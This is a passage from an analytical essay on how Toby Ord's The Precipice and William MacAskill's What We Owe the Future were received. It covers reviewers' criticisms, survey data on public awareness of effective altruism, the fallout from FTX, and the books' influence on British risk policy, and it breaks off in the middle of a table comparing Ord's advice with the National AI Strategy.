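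MacAskill does allow people to favour those close to them. He thinks this changes little, probably because there could be so many future people. He calculates that if the population stays at its present size, future people could outnumber the living by 10,000 to one. Even if each living person counted for a hundred future people, future people would still matter a hundred times as much in total. But Baggini could answer that the numbers matter only if people today can reliably help so many.

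Barton Swaim of the Wall Street Journal was the most dismissive. He found it "mildly amusing" that MacAskill, a 35-year-old "lifelong campus-dweller", thought he knew enough to pronounce on the next million years. City Journal's reviewer, also a 35-year-old academic, thought this unfair. He took more seriously the general objection that nobody can predict the far future, but answered that MacAskill recommends actions that look good in many possible futures, and that people can make some broad predictions, such as that a large asteroid would make extinction more likely.

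City Journal's reviewer doubted that moral progress resembles scientific progress. You could show someone from the past that modern medicine works, but it would be much harder to show them that modern values are better. That is a problem for MacAskill's plan to improve values, but not for his plan to prevent extinction.

In the Washington Post, Christine Emba argued that longtermism is too comfortable because people who don't exist yet can't complain or interfere, so longtermists can help them without "dirty[ing] their hands". City Journal replied that attacking unjust systems is hardly difficult or dangerous in the age of social media. This misses her best point, that nobody can ask future people whether they want the help. But MacAskill argues on their behalf because they can't speak for themselves.

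Two philosophers disliked the tone of What We Owe the Future as much as its conclusions. Kathleen Stock, in UnHerd, called longtermism "unashamedly nerdy". Regina Rini, in the Times Literary Supplement, called the book "more clever than wise" and compared its moral reasoning to "actuarial science fiction". City Journal answered that governments can't avoid such calculations, since during the pandemic they had to weigh children's lost schooling against deaths among vulnerable people.

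Opinion did not split cleanly between left and right. City Journal, which defended MacAskill, belongs to a free-market think tank, and the Wall Street Journal is not a left-wing newspaper. The libertarian magazine Reason titled its review *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* and asked what longtermism offered people who favour limited government.

### The New Yorker's profile

The longest and most influential portrait of MacAskill was probably the New Yorker's *The reluctant prophet of effective altruism* (Lewis-Kraus, 2022). Lewis-Kraus visited him in Oxford and was largely sympathetic to him as a person. MacAskill lived on about £26,000 a year and gave away the rest. He shared a house where buckets caught the leak from an upstairs bathroom. He said he was "very annoying" as a graduate student, when he would order a glass of water at the pub, then refill it with cheap lager from a shop.

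Lewis-Kraus was more doubtful about the movement. It had grown from a loose online group into a faction with about $30 billion, and its attention had moved from the global poor to distant descendants. The article opened with the question of whether MacAskill's followers had "seen our threats clearly, or lost their way". Lewis-Kraus also suspected that longtermism had an emotional appeal. He could see the comfort of taking refuge on "the higher plane of millenarianism" when the present seemed so awful.

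One effective altruist replied that this was backwards, because he found it much harder to think about extinction than about terrible but limited disasters. He still thought the profile was essentially correct and that the movement had become powerful enough to deserve the scrutiny.

### Injustice and billionaires

Political critics argued that longtermism does harm in the present. Crary makes the most systematic case in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, published in Radical Philosophy in spring 2023. She objects to measuring well-being from a detached point of view that covers all times and places. She argues that you can't understand why a group suffers from racism without knowing the history of the institutions that sustain it, and that a method that ignores this history will favour technology and donations over changing those institutions. She thinks this is why rich donors like longtermism,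 since it doesn't question how they made their money and lets them see themselves as saviours.

The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* similarly describes longtermism as "billionaire politics". It discusses what MacAskill's heroes would have thought of him. Emmeline Pankhurst's suffragettes smashed shop windows and set fires, whereas MacAskill suggests talking to friends and family about important ideas without being aggressive.

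A third critique, *What We Owe the Past*, appeared in the journal Logos and objects to how MacAskill uses history. MacAskill rejects the historian Eric Williams's argument that Britain abolished slavery because it had stopped being profitable, and he cites another historian, Robin Blackburn, in support. But Blackburn described his own evidence as consistent with a strong version of Williams's argument. MacAskill also relies on Marcus Rediker's biography of Benjamin Lay, yet leaves out Rediker's point that Lay rejected the values of the marketplace along with slavery. These fair complaints suggest that MacAskill made Lay more acceptable to wealthy readers than he should have, though they don't prove that Williams was right.

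MacAskill's book partly answers the charge that he leaves institutions alone. He says he favours "systemic change" and that solving climate change requires "companies like Shell to go out of business". Rini cited this as evidence that he was "no corporate shill". Crary called it empty rhetoric, because he then recommends giving to effective charities. But some of those charities campaign for political change, so the advice isn't as contradictory as she suggests. MacAskill also warns that a company with AGI could gain enough power to impose its values on everyone, which is some evidence that the book wasn't meant to flatter technology billionaires.

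The critics have better evidence about the movement's closeness to rich donors. *What We Owe the Past* quotes messages from March 2022 in which Musk asked whether MacAskill vouched for Bankman-Fried. "Very much so!" MacAskill replied. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed that November, and he was arrested soon after. The exchange shows poor judgement about a donor and gives critics reason to ask whose interests the movement serves, but it doesn't show that the book's arguments are wrong.

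MacAskill's reply to the charge that longtermism diverts attention from the present is that there is a "remarkable overlap" between what is good for people now and what is good for posterity. He wrote this in *The Case for Longtermism* (2022), a New York Times essay adapted from the book. Air pollution from fossil fuels kills millions of people every year, disproportionately in poor countries, so clean energy helps both present and future people. But the overlap is incomplete, because a donor can't spend the same money on AI safety and bednets. The New Republic reports that Greaves has acknowledged that longtermist reasoning can point away from giving to the global poor. The critics show that large sums went to longtermist projects, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to people in poverty.

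Crary and The New Republic also cite Beckstead's 2013 thesis, which suggested that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries do more to drive innovation. Crary sees a racist strain in this argument. Beckstead later added a note denying that lives in rich countries are intrinsically more valuable and saying that it is generally best for public health to put worse-off countries first. Crary replies that Beckstead has not disowned the reasoning. Neither critic finds the claim in Ord's or MacAskill's book.

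### Climate change

Ord and MacAskill both rank climate change below AI and engineered pandemics as a threat to humanity's long-term future. Torres attacked MacAskill's treatment of climate change in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2022, and other critics shared the concern. The New Republic quotes MacAskill's worst case, in which burning 300 years' worth of fossil fuels warms the world by 7 to 9.5°C. He finds it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilizational collapse". He also writes that warming of 15°C would not pass the lethal limits for crops in most regions. Crary calls his guess that some people would survive such warming "chillingly casual". Her underlying complaint is that focusing on whether humanity survives makes billions of deaths look secondary.

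Ord and MacAskill both write that climate change could do great harm. Ord says that 13°C of warming would be "a global calamity of an unprecedented scale". MacAskill calls the likely damage to poor, tropical farming countries a "colossal injustice", because they did least to cause it. Crary objects that MacAskill presents this damage as a future possibility, although people are already dying, and then doesn't discuss how to respond.

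The New Republic adds that MacAskill does not consider whether mass starvation could lead to war. He does address conflict, but only to note that most researchers think climate change is a small cause of it compared with weak states and slow growth. This is weak support for a claim about extreme warming, since we can infer little from past conflicts about a world 7°C hotter.

Crary also asks why Ord should worry less about climate change merely because it is more likely to cause a catastrophe through political instability than to destroy humanity directly. Ord does count this indirect effect, but even his highest estimate of it leaves climate change far below AI. A reader who preferred Fodor's estimate of 1 in 2,000 for AI to Ord's, however, would rank AI lower, even without counting climate change's indirect effects.

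### Growth and its limits

The philosopher Rupert Read and Torres focus instead on economic growth in *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, a joint review of MacAskill's book. They argue that "stagnation" is a loaded word for an economy that stops growing, because a steady economy can still change in many ways. By their count, humanity has already passed six of the nine *planetary boundaries*, limits that some scientists have proposed for using the Earth's natural systems safely. They blame the attempt to control nature, and think MacAskill would continue it by favouring more people, technology and growth. They also accuse him of the value lock-in he warns against, because in their view he would make today's economic assumptions permanent.

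"Endless growth" misdescribes MacAskill's position. In *The Case for Longtermism* he argues that growth cannot continue at today's pace, because the world economy doubles about every 19 years and at that rate each reachable atom would have to produce a trillion civilisations' worth of output within 10,000 years. He worries that humanity might stagnate when it has dangerous weapons and no defence against them.

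That leaves a disagreement about this century. The New Republic cites the geologist Simon Michaux, who estimates that replacing fossil fuels would take 940 million tons of nickel, or 400 years of mining at present capacity. Mining can expand, and even an economy without growth would need metal for clean energy, though less of it. His estimate is a reason to doubt that clean growth will be easy, but it doesn't show that growth is impossible.

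Read and Torres would remove the danger by giving up the most dangerous technologies. They complain that MacAskill won't consider the option of not building AGI, and they cite the treaties against biological and chemical weapons as precedents. The biological treaty is not very reassuring, because the body that oversees it has a smaller budget than an average McDonald's restaurant, as Chivers noted in his review of Ord. MacAskill has since moved some way towards the critics. In 2022 he was unsure whether to speed up AI, but by 2025 he recommended slowing the intelligence explosion.

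*Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* ends with a choice between two worlds. In World A, 20 billion people live at once, "party hard" and ruin everything, so humanity ends with them. In World B, each generation has a million people and humanity lasts 300,000 years, for a total of 10 billion people. Read and Torres say longtermists would choose World A because it has more happy people, and conclude that longtermists don't really care about the future. If all the lives are equally good, the total view does favour World A, and many readers will count this against that view. But people can be longtermists without accepting the total view, and Ord's argument that each generation should pass on what it inherited clearly favours World B.

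### Did MacAskill soften his view for the public?

*The Long, Long, Long Run*, a review by Rob Reich and Lorenzo Manuali for Democracy, makes the strongest version of this charge. Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, had spent six years on the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator close to effective altruism, so he was not hostile to the movement as a whole. He and Manuali argue that strong longtermism is radical and few people would accept it, while the weaker view in the book is common sense. They say people who care about their own and the next few generations already have enough reason to act on pandemics, climate change and AI. They conclude that "branding and PR concerns" led MacAskill to publish the weaker view.

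Much of their evidence comes from MacAskill's 2019 post about what "longtermism" should mean. When he proposed the word in 2017, he defined it as the strong view. Two years later he distinguished three views:

- longtermism, which is particularly concerned that the long run goes well;
- strong longtermism, on which long-run outcomes are what people should be most concerned about;
- very strong longtermism, on which long-run outcomes are overwhelmingly important.

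He now wanted to use the plain word for the first view, partly because he expected the public to like it. He also compared it with other movements. Environmentalists say that protecting the environment is important, but not that it always matters most. The philosophies he could think of that did make such a claim were totalitarian Marxism and fascism, and he did not want to imitate them.

A commenter on the post suggested a weaker definition that would include people who care about the future but discount it modestly. MacAskill refused, because even a discount of 1.5 per cent a year makes everything beyond a few centuries practically irrelevant. But he added that he would be most likely to change his mind if the weaker version attracted many more people.

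Reich and Manuali also quote a 2019 draft of the paper on strong longtermism, in which Greaves and MacAskill wrote that people can often "simply ignore" the effects of an action in its first 100 or even 1,000 years, except to break ties. They later removed the passage, and MacAskill told a reporter they feared it was misleading. Reich and Manuali infer that the reason wasn't philosophical, but it may have been, since authors also cut sentences that misstate their view. The change softened the paper's language more than its thesis, because the published version still argues that the best options are close to the best for the far future.

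The near-absence of digital people from the book, which Torres also criticises, is harder to assess. MacAskill said he had no space for them, but the book gives several pages to rows of small figures, each standing for 10 billion people. He could have fitted in a few paragraphs on digital people and chose not to. But he did little to hide the idea. In the same Reddit answer, he called the topic really important and linked to a paper by Bostrom about it. In its blurb, the publisher told readers to prepare for a planet "where the smartest beings are digital". MacAskill also didn't need digital people for his argument, which already works with 80 trillion human beings.

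This evidence shows that MacAskill considered public appeal when he chose his definition, and perhaps his topics, but not that he deceived anyone about what he believed. Anyone who thinks the long-term future is the top priority must also think it is an important one, so he could sincerely defend the weaker claim. He explains the difference between the two views in an appendix, but a short statement of his own leanings in the main text would have answered most of the complaint.

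Reich and Manuali's dilemma also leaves out value lock-in, the danger whose importance depends most on longtermism, though they credit the book with drawing attention to it and to extinction and AI safety.

### Why the two receptions differed

The collapse of Bankman-Fried's company can't be the main reason, because Swaim, Emba, Stock and Rini had published their objections before it happened. It did make the later criticism harsher, and Crary, Reich and Manuali, and Read and Torres all mention it.

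No reviewer compared how the two books were received, so the remaining explanations are inferences. The difference in subject probably mattered most. Ord spends most of his book on dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid, whereas MacAskill asks readers to accept disputed claims about future people and the value of creating happy lives. Holt and Appleyard both praised Ord's account of the risks but doubted his philosophy. If reviewers generally felt this way, a more philosophical book would have divided them more.

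Timing probably helped Ord too, because his book came out as readers were learning from a pandemic what a global disaster was like. MacAskill's appeared during a war in Europe and a rise in the cost of living, and Baggini remarked that on MacAskill's view such things would become "mere details of history".

By 2022 the movement was also much richer and better known. The New Republic thought longtermism was significant because Musk had endorsed it, and Reich and Manuali opened with the magazine covers and the publicity. These critics used MacAskill's book to judge a powerful movement. Crary did the same in 2023, and condemned Ord's treatment of climate change along with MacAskill's. Chivers had reported Ord's conclusions in 2020 without criticizing them.

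## Did the books change what the public thinks or draw people into the field?

In *Announcing What We Owe the Future*, his March 2022 appeal for pre-orders, MacAskill said he hoped to change "how society thinks about the interests of future people". He particularly wanted to reach philanthropists, policymakers and people choosing careers. For the book to have this effect, people would have to get it, remember its ideas, agree with them and act on them. Surveys give good evidence of how many people know of the ideas, but there is much less evidence on the other steps.

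### Copies sold and given away

Neither book seems to have a public sales total. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum once asked how many copies of *What We Owe the Future* had sold, or how to estimate the number. The book's place on the bestseller list shows only how its sales compared with those of other books that week.

Free copies are better documented. The organisation 80,000 Hours spent $1.04 million in 2022 on books for new newsletter subscribers, out of a marketing budget of $2.65 million, which was up from about $120,000 the year before. Subscribers could choose *The Precipice*, *Doing Good Better* or 80,000 Hours' own careers guide, which accounted for more than half of the orders. About 167,000 people subscribed that year. Even if all of them had ordered a book, fewer than 83,500 would have chosen one of the other two titles, and only some of those would have chosen *The Precipice*.

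The offer was still open in November 2026 and by then included *What We Owe the Future*. 80,000 Hours tells subscribers that the book presents influencing the distant future as "the key moral priority of our time", which is a stronger claim than the one MacAskill chose to defend.

Many people who order a free book read at least some of it. In a survey of recipients, 89 per cent said they had done so, and 38 per cent said they had read the whole book. The head of marketing at 80,000 Hours warned that both figures are probably too high, because keen readers are more likely to answer and people exaggerate how much they read. The figures also combine all three titles.

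### How many people have heard of the ideas

*How many people have heard of effective altruism?* reports a survey of 6,130 American adults in April 2022, four months before MacAskill's book came out. It was run by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that surveys both the public and the effective altruism movement. Respondents chose the terms they recognised from a list, and anyone who selected "effective altruism" had to explain it, because people often claim to recognise a phrase that merely sounds familiar. The researchers judged the explanations by a loose standard, which accepted vague but broadly right answers, and a strict one, which required details that a person could hardly guess from the words alone.

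Even the strict standard probably passed some people who were bluffing. The list included "gastronomic realism", a term so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of it. About 3 per cent of the whole sample claimed to know it, compared with 10 per cent of those who met the strict standard. The researchers suspected that some people had looked up effective altruism before explaining it.

Rethink Priorities has asked similar questions several times since. The 2023 figures below come from *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA?* (2023), a reply to a YouGov poll in which 22 per cent said they were familiar with the movement. The 2025 figures come from a Rethink Priorities survey of about 5,600 adults.

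| Date | Claimed to have heard of effective altruism | Passed the loose test | Passed the strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| February to April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | About 1% or less |

These results give no sign of a large rise in awareness after August 2022. They don't show that awareness fell either, because the researchers did not judge the explanations in the same way each time.

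Longtermism is even less familiar. In 2025, 5 per cent of Americans claimed to have heard of it, fewer than the 8 per cent who claimed to know "globally neutral advocacy", a term the researchers had invented. The figure for longtermism had not clearly changed since 2024, when the surveys began. No comparable figure exists from before MacAskill's book, so the surveys can't show whether its launch had any effect.

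In April 2022, before *What We Owe the Future* came out, 2.1 per cent of Americans said they had heard of MacAskill. In 2025, after the magazine profiles, podcasts and television, the figure was between 1 and 2 per cent, about the same as for a made-up name.

However, a national survey could easily miss the effect of a successful book. The United States has roughly 260 million adults, so even 200,000 American readers would be less than 0.1 per cent of them. MacAskill also cared most about reaching people with unusual influence, and awareness of the movement is higher among the highly educated. In April 2022, 4.1 per cent of students at the top 50 universities passed the strict test, compared with 2.8 per cent of all students. Awareness could have risen among such people without changing the national figure.

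Interest in effective altruism rose at least briefly around the publication of *What We Owe the Future*. Until July 2022, the homepage of the movement's main website usually had 10,000 to 20,000 views a month. In October it had about 50,000, most likely because of publicity for the book. Google searches for "effective altruism" also rose around publication, but soon fell back. Homepage views nearly doubled in November, but by then the movement was in the news because of fraud.

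### Whether anyone changed their mind

Piper thought the public had received *What We Owe the Future* well, but that effective altruists who had doubted longtermism before the book still did. The people she knew who worked on problems such as clean water doubted that anyone could predictably improve future people's lives, though they almost never denied that those people matter. She didn't think MacAskill had answered this doubt. This is one well-informed writer's impression, but it suggests that a book could persuade readers that future people matter without changing what they work on.

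Most people respond well to a short description of effective altruism. In the 2025 survey, 57 per cent of those who had not heard of it reacted positively and 7 per cent negatively. *Pulse 2024* found 64 per cent positive and 9 per cent negative. But the description was mostly about using evidence to choose charities and mentioned risks to the long-term future only at the end, so someone could like it and still reject longtermism.

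Rethink Priorities' *Testing framings of EA and longtermism* provides more direct evidence. In its experiments, an appeal based on longtermism did worse than one based on reducing global catastrophic risks. One reader found this puzzling, since many such catastrophes would also unfold over a long time. The result suggests that Ord's subject was easier to promote than MacAskill's, which fits the reviews.

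The experiments tested short messages, and someone who spends ten hours reading a book may react differently. A better test would send the book to half of a randomly chosen group and ask everyone the same questions some months later. The 2022 forecasting tournament showed that long exposure to an argument doesn't always persuade people, though Aird admitted that Ord's numbers had shifted his own.

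### What brings people into the movement

Surveys of effective altruists give little sign that either book introduced many people to the movement. For *EA Survey 2022*, Willem Sleegers and David Moss asked members where they had first heard of effective altruism. Personal contacts accounted for 22.6 per cent, 80,000 Hours for 13.5 per cent, and books, articles and blogs together for 13.1 per cent. Among books, Peter Singer's were by far the most common answer, followed by *Doing Good Better* and then *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

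The 2022 survey came too soon to show much effect from *What We Owe the Future*, but *The Precipice* had been out for two years. When members answered the same question in 2024, 111 mentioned a book. About 30 per cent of those named *Doing Good Better*, and neither *The Precipice* nor *What We Owe the Future* was among the four most common titles. Three people said they had first heard of the movement from the New Yorker's profile of MacAskill, and another three from articles about Bankman-Fried or his company.

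These answers may understate the books' effect. A person might hear of effective altruism from a friend and then decide to work on pandemics after reading Ord. In 2024, 36 per cent of highly engaged members said a book had been important in getting them involved, compared with 18 per cent of the less engaged, but the question didn't ask which book. The surveys would also miss someone who read *The Precipice* and took a job in AI safety without ever joining the movement.

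A small trial shows how hard it is to count recruits even when the organisers know who received a book. *TikTok DGB giveaway results* reports that 359 people asked for a copy of *Doing Good Better* offered through TikTok videos, but only 58 answered a later survey. Of those, 35 had read at least some of the book, six had changed or increased their donations, and four had become more involved in effective altruism.

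The organisers estimated that about 25 of the 359, or about 7 per cent, had become more involved, assuming that people who didn't reply had behaved like those who did. If none of the people who didn't reply had become more involved, the rate would be about 1 per cent. People who ask for a free book about doing good might have become more involved without it.

Career changes also take time. 80,000 Hours has found that people take about two years, on average, to change their plans after first hearing of the organisation. For someone who read *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022, those two years included the collapse of FTX and the release of ChatGPT, so even that reader might not know how much the book had influenced them.

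### The collapse of FTX

FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt on 11 November 2022, 87 days after *What We Owe the Future* came out in the United States. MacAskill advised the FTX Future Fund, which gave the company's money to longtermist projects. Nick Beckstead, whose thesis had supplied the idea of trajectory change, ran the fund. MacAskill and the fund's staff resigned as the company collapsed.

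After that, some reviewers judged the book partly by its author's connection to Bankman-Fried. The academic review *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill* described the FTX affair as "epistemic hubris", in which people trusted a confident founder when they should have consulted experts. It said criticism of MacAskill was appropriate but should not be too harsh. *What We Owe the Past* called the affair "a bad look" for someone who had built his career on a commitment to all of humanity's future.

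MacAskill could say little in reply. He explained in *Personal reflections on FTX* (MacAskill, 2024) that he drafted a post soon after the collapse, but his lawyers advised him not to speak publicly. He had another post ready by March 2023, but by then the law firm Mintz was investigating on behalf of Effective Ventures, a charity whose British board he sat on. Mintz feared that his account would influence other witnesses, and he recalls its lawyers telling him that they might resign if he published. He did not discuss FTX at length until podcasts released in April 2024, 17 months after the bankruptcy.

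In a short forum comment in 2023, MacAskill said he had no idea Bankman-Fried was misusing customers' money, and that he would distance himself from the idea that he was "the face of" effective altruism. He also announced that the paperback would appear that September, along with Spanish, German and Finnish translations. Promotion of the hardback had relied on dozens of interviews with MacAskill. The paperback came out just before Bankman-Fried's trial, when MacAskill still couldn't properly answer the question interviewers most wanted to ask.

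The scandal also raised doubts about the ideas. In a comment on MacAskill's 2024 account, forum member Ryan Carey argued that Bankman-Fried's outlook was best understood as an extreme variant of effective altruism. MacAskill's book does not support fraud, because it insists on respecting people's rights. But critics already thought that someone concerned with very large numbers of future people could be tempted to ignore such limits, and they could now cite Bankman-Fried as a notorious example.

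Most of the public did not connect effective altruism with FTX. According to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, about 99 per cent of Americans who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX when asked about the movement. Among 233 university students who had come across it, 13 brought up FTX or Bankman-Fried. In 2025, people who passed the strict test and had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who passed but had not heard of FTX. Some of that gap may reflect other differences between people who follow financial news and those who do not. That year, 20 per cent of Americans recognised Bankman-Fried's name, at least ten times as many as recognised MacAskill's.

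The damage was much greater among the people most likely to recommend the book. Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, based on a December 2022 survey of effective altruists, reports that about half had new concerns about the leaders of the movement's central organisations. Of 951 members who rated their satisfaction before and after FTX's collapse, 43 per cent gave the later period a lower score and 4 per cent gave it a higher one. New pledges to Giving What We Can fell by about 70 per cent from 2022 to 2023. Lost funding may explain part of that fall, and the book's publicity may have made the 2022 figure unusually high.

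Crary (2023) wrote that longtermism had been "publicly thrashed" over the FTX scandal but was still rich enough to repair its reputation and keep recruiting. The scandal makes the effect of *What We Owe the Future* harder to assess, because it would have hidden any progress the book was slowly making in winning people over in the autumn of 2022.

### Why the books can't take credit for public fear of AI

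OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, 19 days after the bankruptcy. In March 2023 an open letter called on AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months. In May, leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

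By September 2026, 73 per cent of Americans in a Quinnipiac poll were somewhat or very concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Ord and MacAskill had hoped people would take a similar concern seriously, but too few people know of their ideas to explain the result. Even if everyone who claimed in a 2025 survey to have heard of longtermism had learned of it from one of the two books, and worried about AI for that reason alone, they would account for at most 5 of the 73 percentage points. The 2025 survey also found that 62 per cent of Americans had heard of OpenAI, seven points more than in 2024. Rethink Priorities linked that rise to the popularity of ChatGPT.

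The poll also doesn't measure support for longtermism, since people can fear AI for their own sake and their children's. Ord and MacAskill had little influence on some of the later warnings, since Yudkowsky was writing about the dangers of superintelligence well before *The Precipice*.

The books could have influenced the public indirectly, through journalists who covered the 2023 letters or researchers who signed them. A poll of the public can't detect that. Someone would have to ask the journalists and signatories what they had read and when they began to worry.

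## Did the books influence governments and the United Nations?

Ord's ideas appear in several government and UN documents, and he advised some of the bodies that produced them. A poll can't detect a book's influence on a few dozen officials, so finding it means reading what they wrote. The best evidence is a citation of the book or its author in an official text. It is also good evidence if the author gave advice, testified or helped with the writing. A resemblance between a text and the book is weaker evidence, because both may draw on older work. Timing alone shows very little, since the World Health Organization declared Covid a pandemic six days after *The Precipice* came out in Britain, and the pandemic could also explain later official interest in such risks.

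A citation alone doesn't show that a book changed a decision. Politicians often quote philosophers to support decisions they have already made, so it also matters what each document citing the books committed anyone to do.

### Boris Johnson's speech

The clearest citation comes from Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2021. According to the official transcript, *PM speech at the UN General Assembly* (Johnson, 2021), he began with the fossil record. He said that the average mammalian species lasts about a million years and that humanity has existed for about 200,000, so if the million years were a human life of 80 years, humanity would now be 16. He then quoted "the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord", who had written that we are "just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble". The comparison and the quoted words come from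 *The Precipice*, though Johnson didn't name the book.

Johnson used them to introduce a speech about climate change. Britain was about to host the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow, and he wanted other countries to promise more on "coal, cars, cash and trees". He repeated Britain's target of cutting emissions to 68 per cent below their 1990 level by 2030. He also repeated a promise of £11.6 billion to help other countries deal with climate change, made two years earlier, before Ord's book was published. He mentioned AI once, as a way to produce more food, and Covid mainly as a case of gloomy scientists being right. He made no promise about engineered pandemics or unaligned AI.

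Ord's book gives little support to Johnson's use of it. Ord ranks climate change far below AI as a risk, and he doesn't share Johnson's fear that people will make the planet "effectively uninhabitable". Johnson was also interested in technological dangers before he cited Ord. In 2019 he had asked the same assembly whether AI would bring helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". The later speech shows that somebody in Downing Street knew Ord's work and liked his phrase, but not that the book changed any policy.

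The phrase could have reached the speech through Ord's work advising the government. *Future Proof* (Ord and Mercer, 2021), a report published three months before the speech, includes a biography of Ord that lists the Prime Minister's Office, the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science among the bodies he had advised.

### What Ord asked Britain to do

Ord's most detailed advice to the British government is in the evidence he sent to a House of Lords inquiry in the winter of 2020–21. In *Three lines of defence*, he reprinted the whole risk table from *The Precipice* and attached a costed plan for reorganising how the government handles extreme risks. He took the plan's structure from private companies, which often separate the people who manage a risk from those who supervise them and those who audit the result.

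Under the plan, eight small units inside government departments would manage particular dangers, such as AI, biological threats and power grid failures. A new deputy national security adviser, with a staff of ten, would make sure the units did their work. An independent institute of 13 people would check on everyone and publish advice. The three layers would cost £4.12 million a year, and Ord wanted another £4.14 million for the adviser to spend on the first improvements. He said that philanthropists might contribute around £5 million, and that about 20 experts had expressed interest in jobs at the new bodies.

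The plan was cheap. Its AI unit would have had three officials and cost £260,000 a year. Ord also wanted Britain to call for a "Treaty on the Risks to the Future of Humanity". He set out the domestic part of the plan in a separate FHI working paper, *Proposal for a New ‘Three Lines of Defence’ Approach* (2021).

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank run by Angus Mercer, then published *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and colleagues, 2021) on 2 June 2021. It had eleven authors, mostly from FHI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Axios' *The world needs a chief risk officer* (2021) described Ord as the project's leader and quoted the report's claim that people live with "an unsustainably high level of extreme risk".

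*Future Proof* is good evidence that Ord tried to turn *The Precipice* into policy. Campaigners sometimes also cite it as proof that the book influenced government, but outsiders wrote it and no minister had to act on it. In announcing it, the Future of Humanity Institute stressed the lesson of Covid as much as the book's longer list of dangers. British planners had prepared for influenza but faced a coronavirus, which *Future Proof* described as preparing "to fight the last war".

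### The Lords inquiry

The House of Lords set up its committee on risk planning in October 2020, and the committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. The report lists Ord among its witnesses. Four of his co-authors on *Future Proof* also gave evidence: Cassidy Nelson, Gregory Lewis, Piers Millett and Sam Hilton. Nelson and Millett, both at FHI, testified in person, and the committee quoted both on biological threats.

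But Ord's evidence was one contribution among many. The committee heard from 85 people in person and received 99 written submissions. Its witnesses included generals, insurers, emergency planners, former chief scientific advisers and three novelists.

The committee's main proposal was an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, led by a Government Chief Risk Officer, which would audit the government's plans and commission independent research. This resembles Ord's plan, since both would appoint one senior person and have outsiders check the government's work. But Ord wanted a deputy national security adviser and a separate institute, while the committee put the official and the auditors in one body.

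In the passage before its recommendation, the committee credits other people. The statistician David Spiegelhalter had asked for a prominent person or body to scrutinise preparations. Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, argued that this scrutiny had to be independent because no minister would persuade the Treasury to spend money on "something that is not happening". The committee might well have made the same recommendation without Ord's submission.

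The committee also agreed with Ord that Britain neglected unlikely disasters. The government's confidential risk assessment looked only two years ahead, and the committee wanted five years for most risks and a separate 15-year assessment for slow or very unlikely ones. Ord's evidence contained a similar complaint, in an extract from a paper by Hilton and Caroline Baylon of CSER. But the committee was probably influenced more by Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, who had told it that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer".

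The committee's definition of an extreme risk also draws little on *The Precipice*. It covers events that would cause widespread damage to society and stop the government achieving its strategic objectives. A severe solar storm or a long power cut could qualify, though neither would necessarily threaten humanity's future. The committee also treated climate change as one of the largest dangers facing the world, which Ord does not.

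The committee could have become interested in human extinction without Ord, because the astronomer Martin Rees was a member. Rees co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), and in *Our Final Century* (2003) he gave civilisation no better than even odds of surviving to 2100. When peers debated the report in January 2023, the minister who replied said that Rees had "fathered—or perhaps grandfathered" it, according to the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report)* (2023). CSER's *Written evidence (RSK0063)* also defined existential risk in Bostrom's words, so the committee would have met the concept even without Ord's submission.

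### What the government did with the advice

A parliamentary committee can only make recommendations. In March 2022, the UK Government (2022) replied that it agreed with "the spirit" of the report, accepted many of the recommendations and promised to consider others. It said it had identified many of the improvements "separately through our own internal lessons learned exercises" after Covid. This is plausible because Covid had exposed many of the same faults, although governments often claim to have already thought of good ideas.

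UK ministers did not create the post of chief risk officer. Civil Service World's *MPs renew call for government to create chief risk officer role* reports that MPs repeated the demand, complaining that "no-one in government is tasked with forming an overarching view" of risks that affect several departments. A witness later told a UK parliamentary committee that the appointment "has not happened".

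In the 2023 National Risk Register, the government extended the period over which it assessed accidents and natural hazards to five years, as the committee had wanted, but kept two years for deliberate attacks. This is the most concrete change that matches what Ord and his colleagues had asked for, though several people better placed to influence the government had asked for it too.

Ministers knew of FHI. *Extreme Risks and The UK National Resilience Strategy*, a February 2022 paper by Ord, Mercer and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of CSER, recommended regular meetings between the world's chief risk officers and, eventually, a UN treaty. Its full text cites Ord's one-in-six estimate and a remark about following FHI's work by Penny Mordaunt, the minister who had answered the Lords committee's questions about risk planning. Her remark supports the view that Ord's institute had the government's attention,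 but it concerns the institute's work in general and was cited by people who were lobbying her government.

### A sentence about unaligned AGI

On the day of Johnson's speech, his government published a ten-year plan for AI, the *National AI Strategy* (2021). Most of it is about skills, investment and making Britain attractive to technology companies. Near the end, however, the government says it takes seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", which is the largest danger in Ord's table. Few governments had made a statement like this before.

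The strategy credits the AI Council, a group of outside advisers whose roadmap had called for a national plan earlier that year. The passage on AGI doesn't cite Ord or anyone else. The date it shares with Johnson's speech doesn't show that Ord influenced the strategy, since the two texts had different subjects and authors.

The evidence from resemblance is better here than in the Lords report, because three of the tasks in the strategy are close to things that Ord had asked for a few months earlier:

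| Ord's evidence to the Lords | National AI Strategy |
|---|---|
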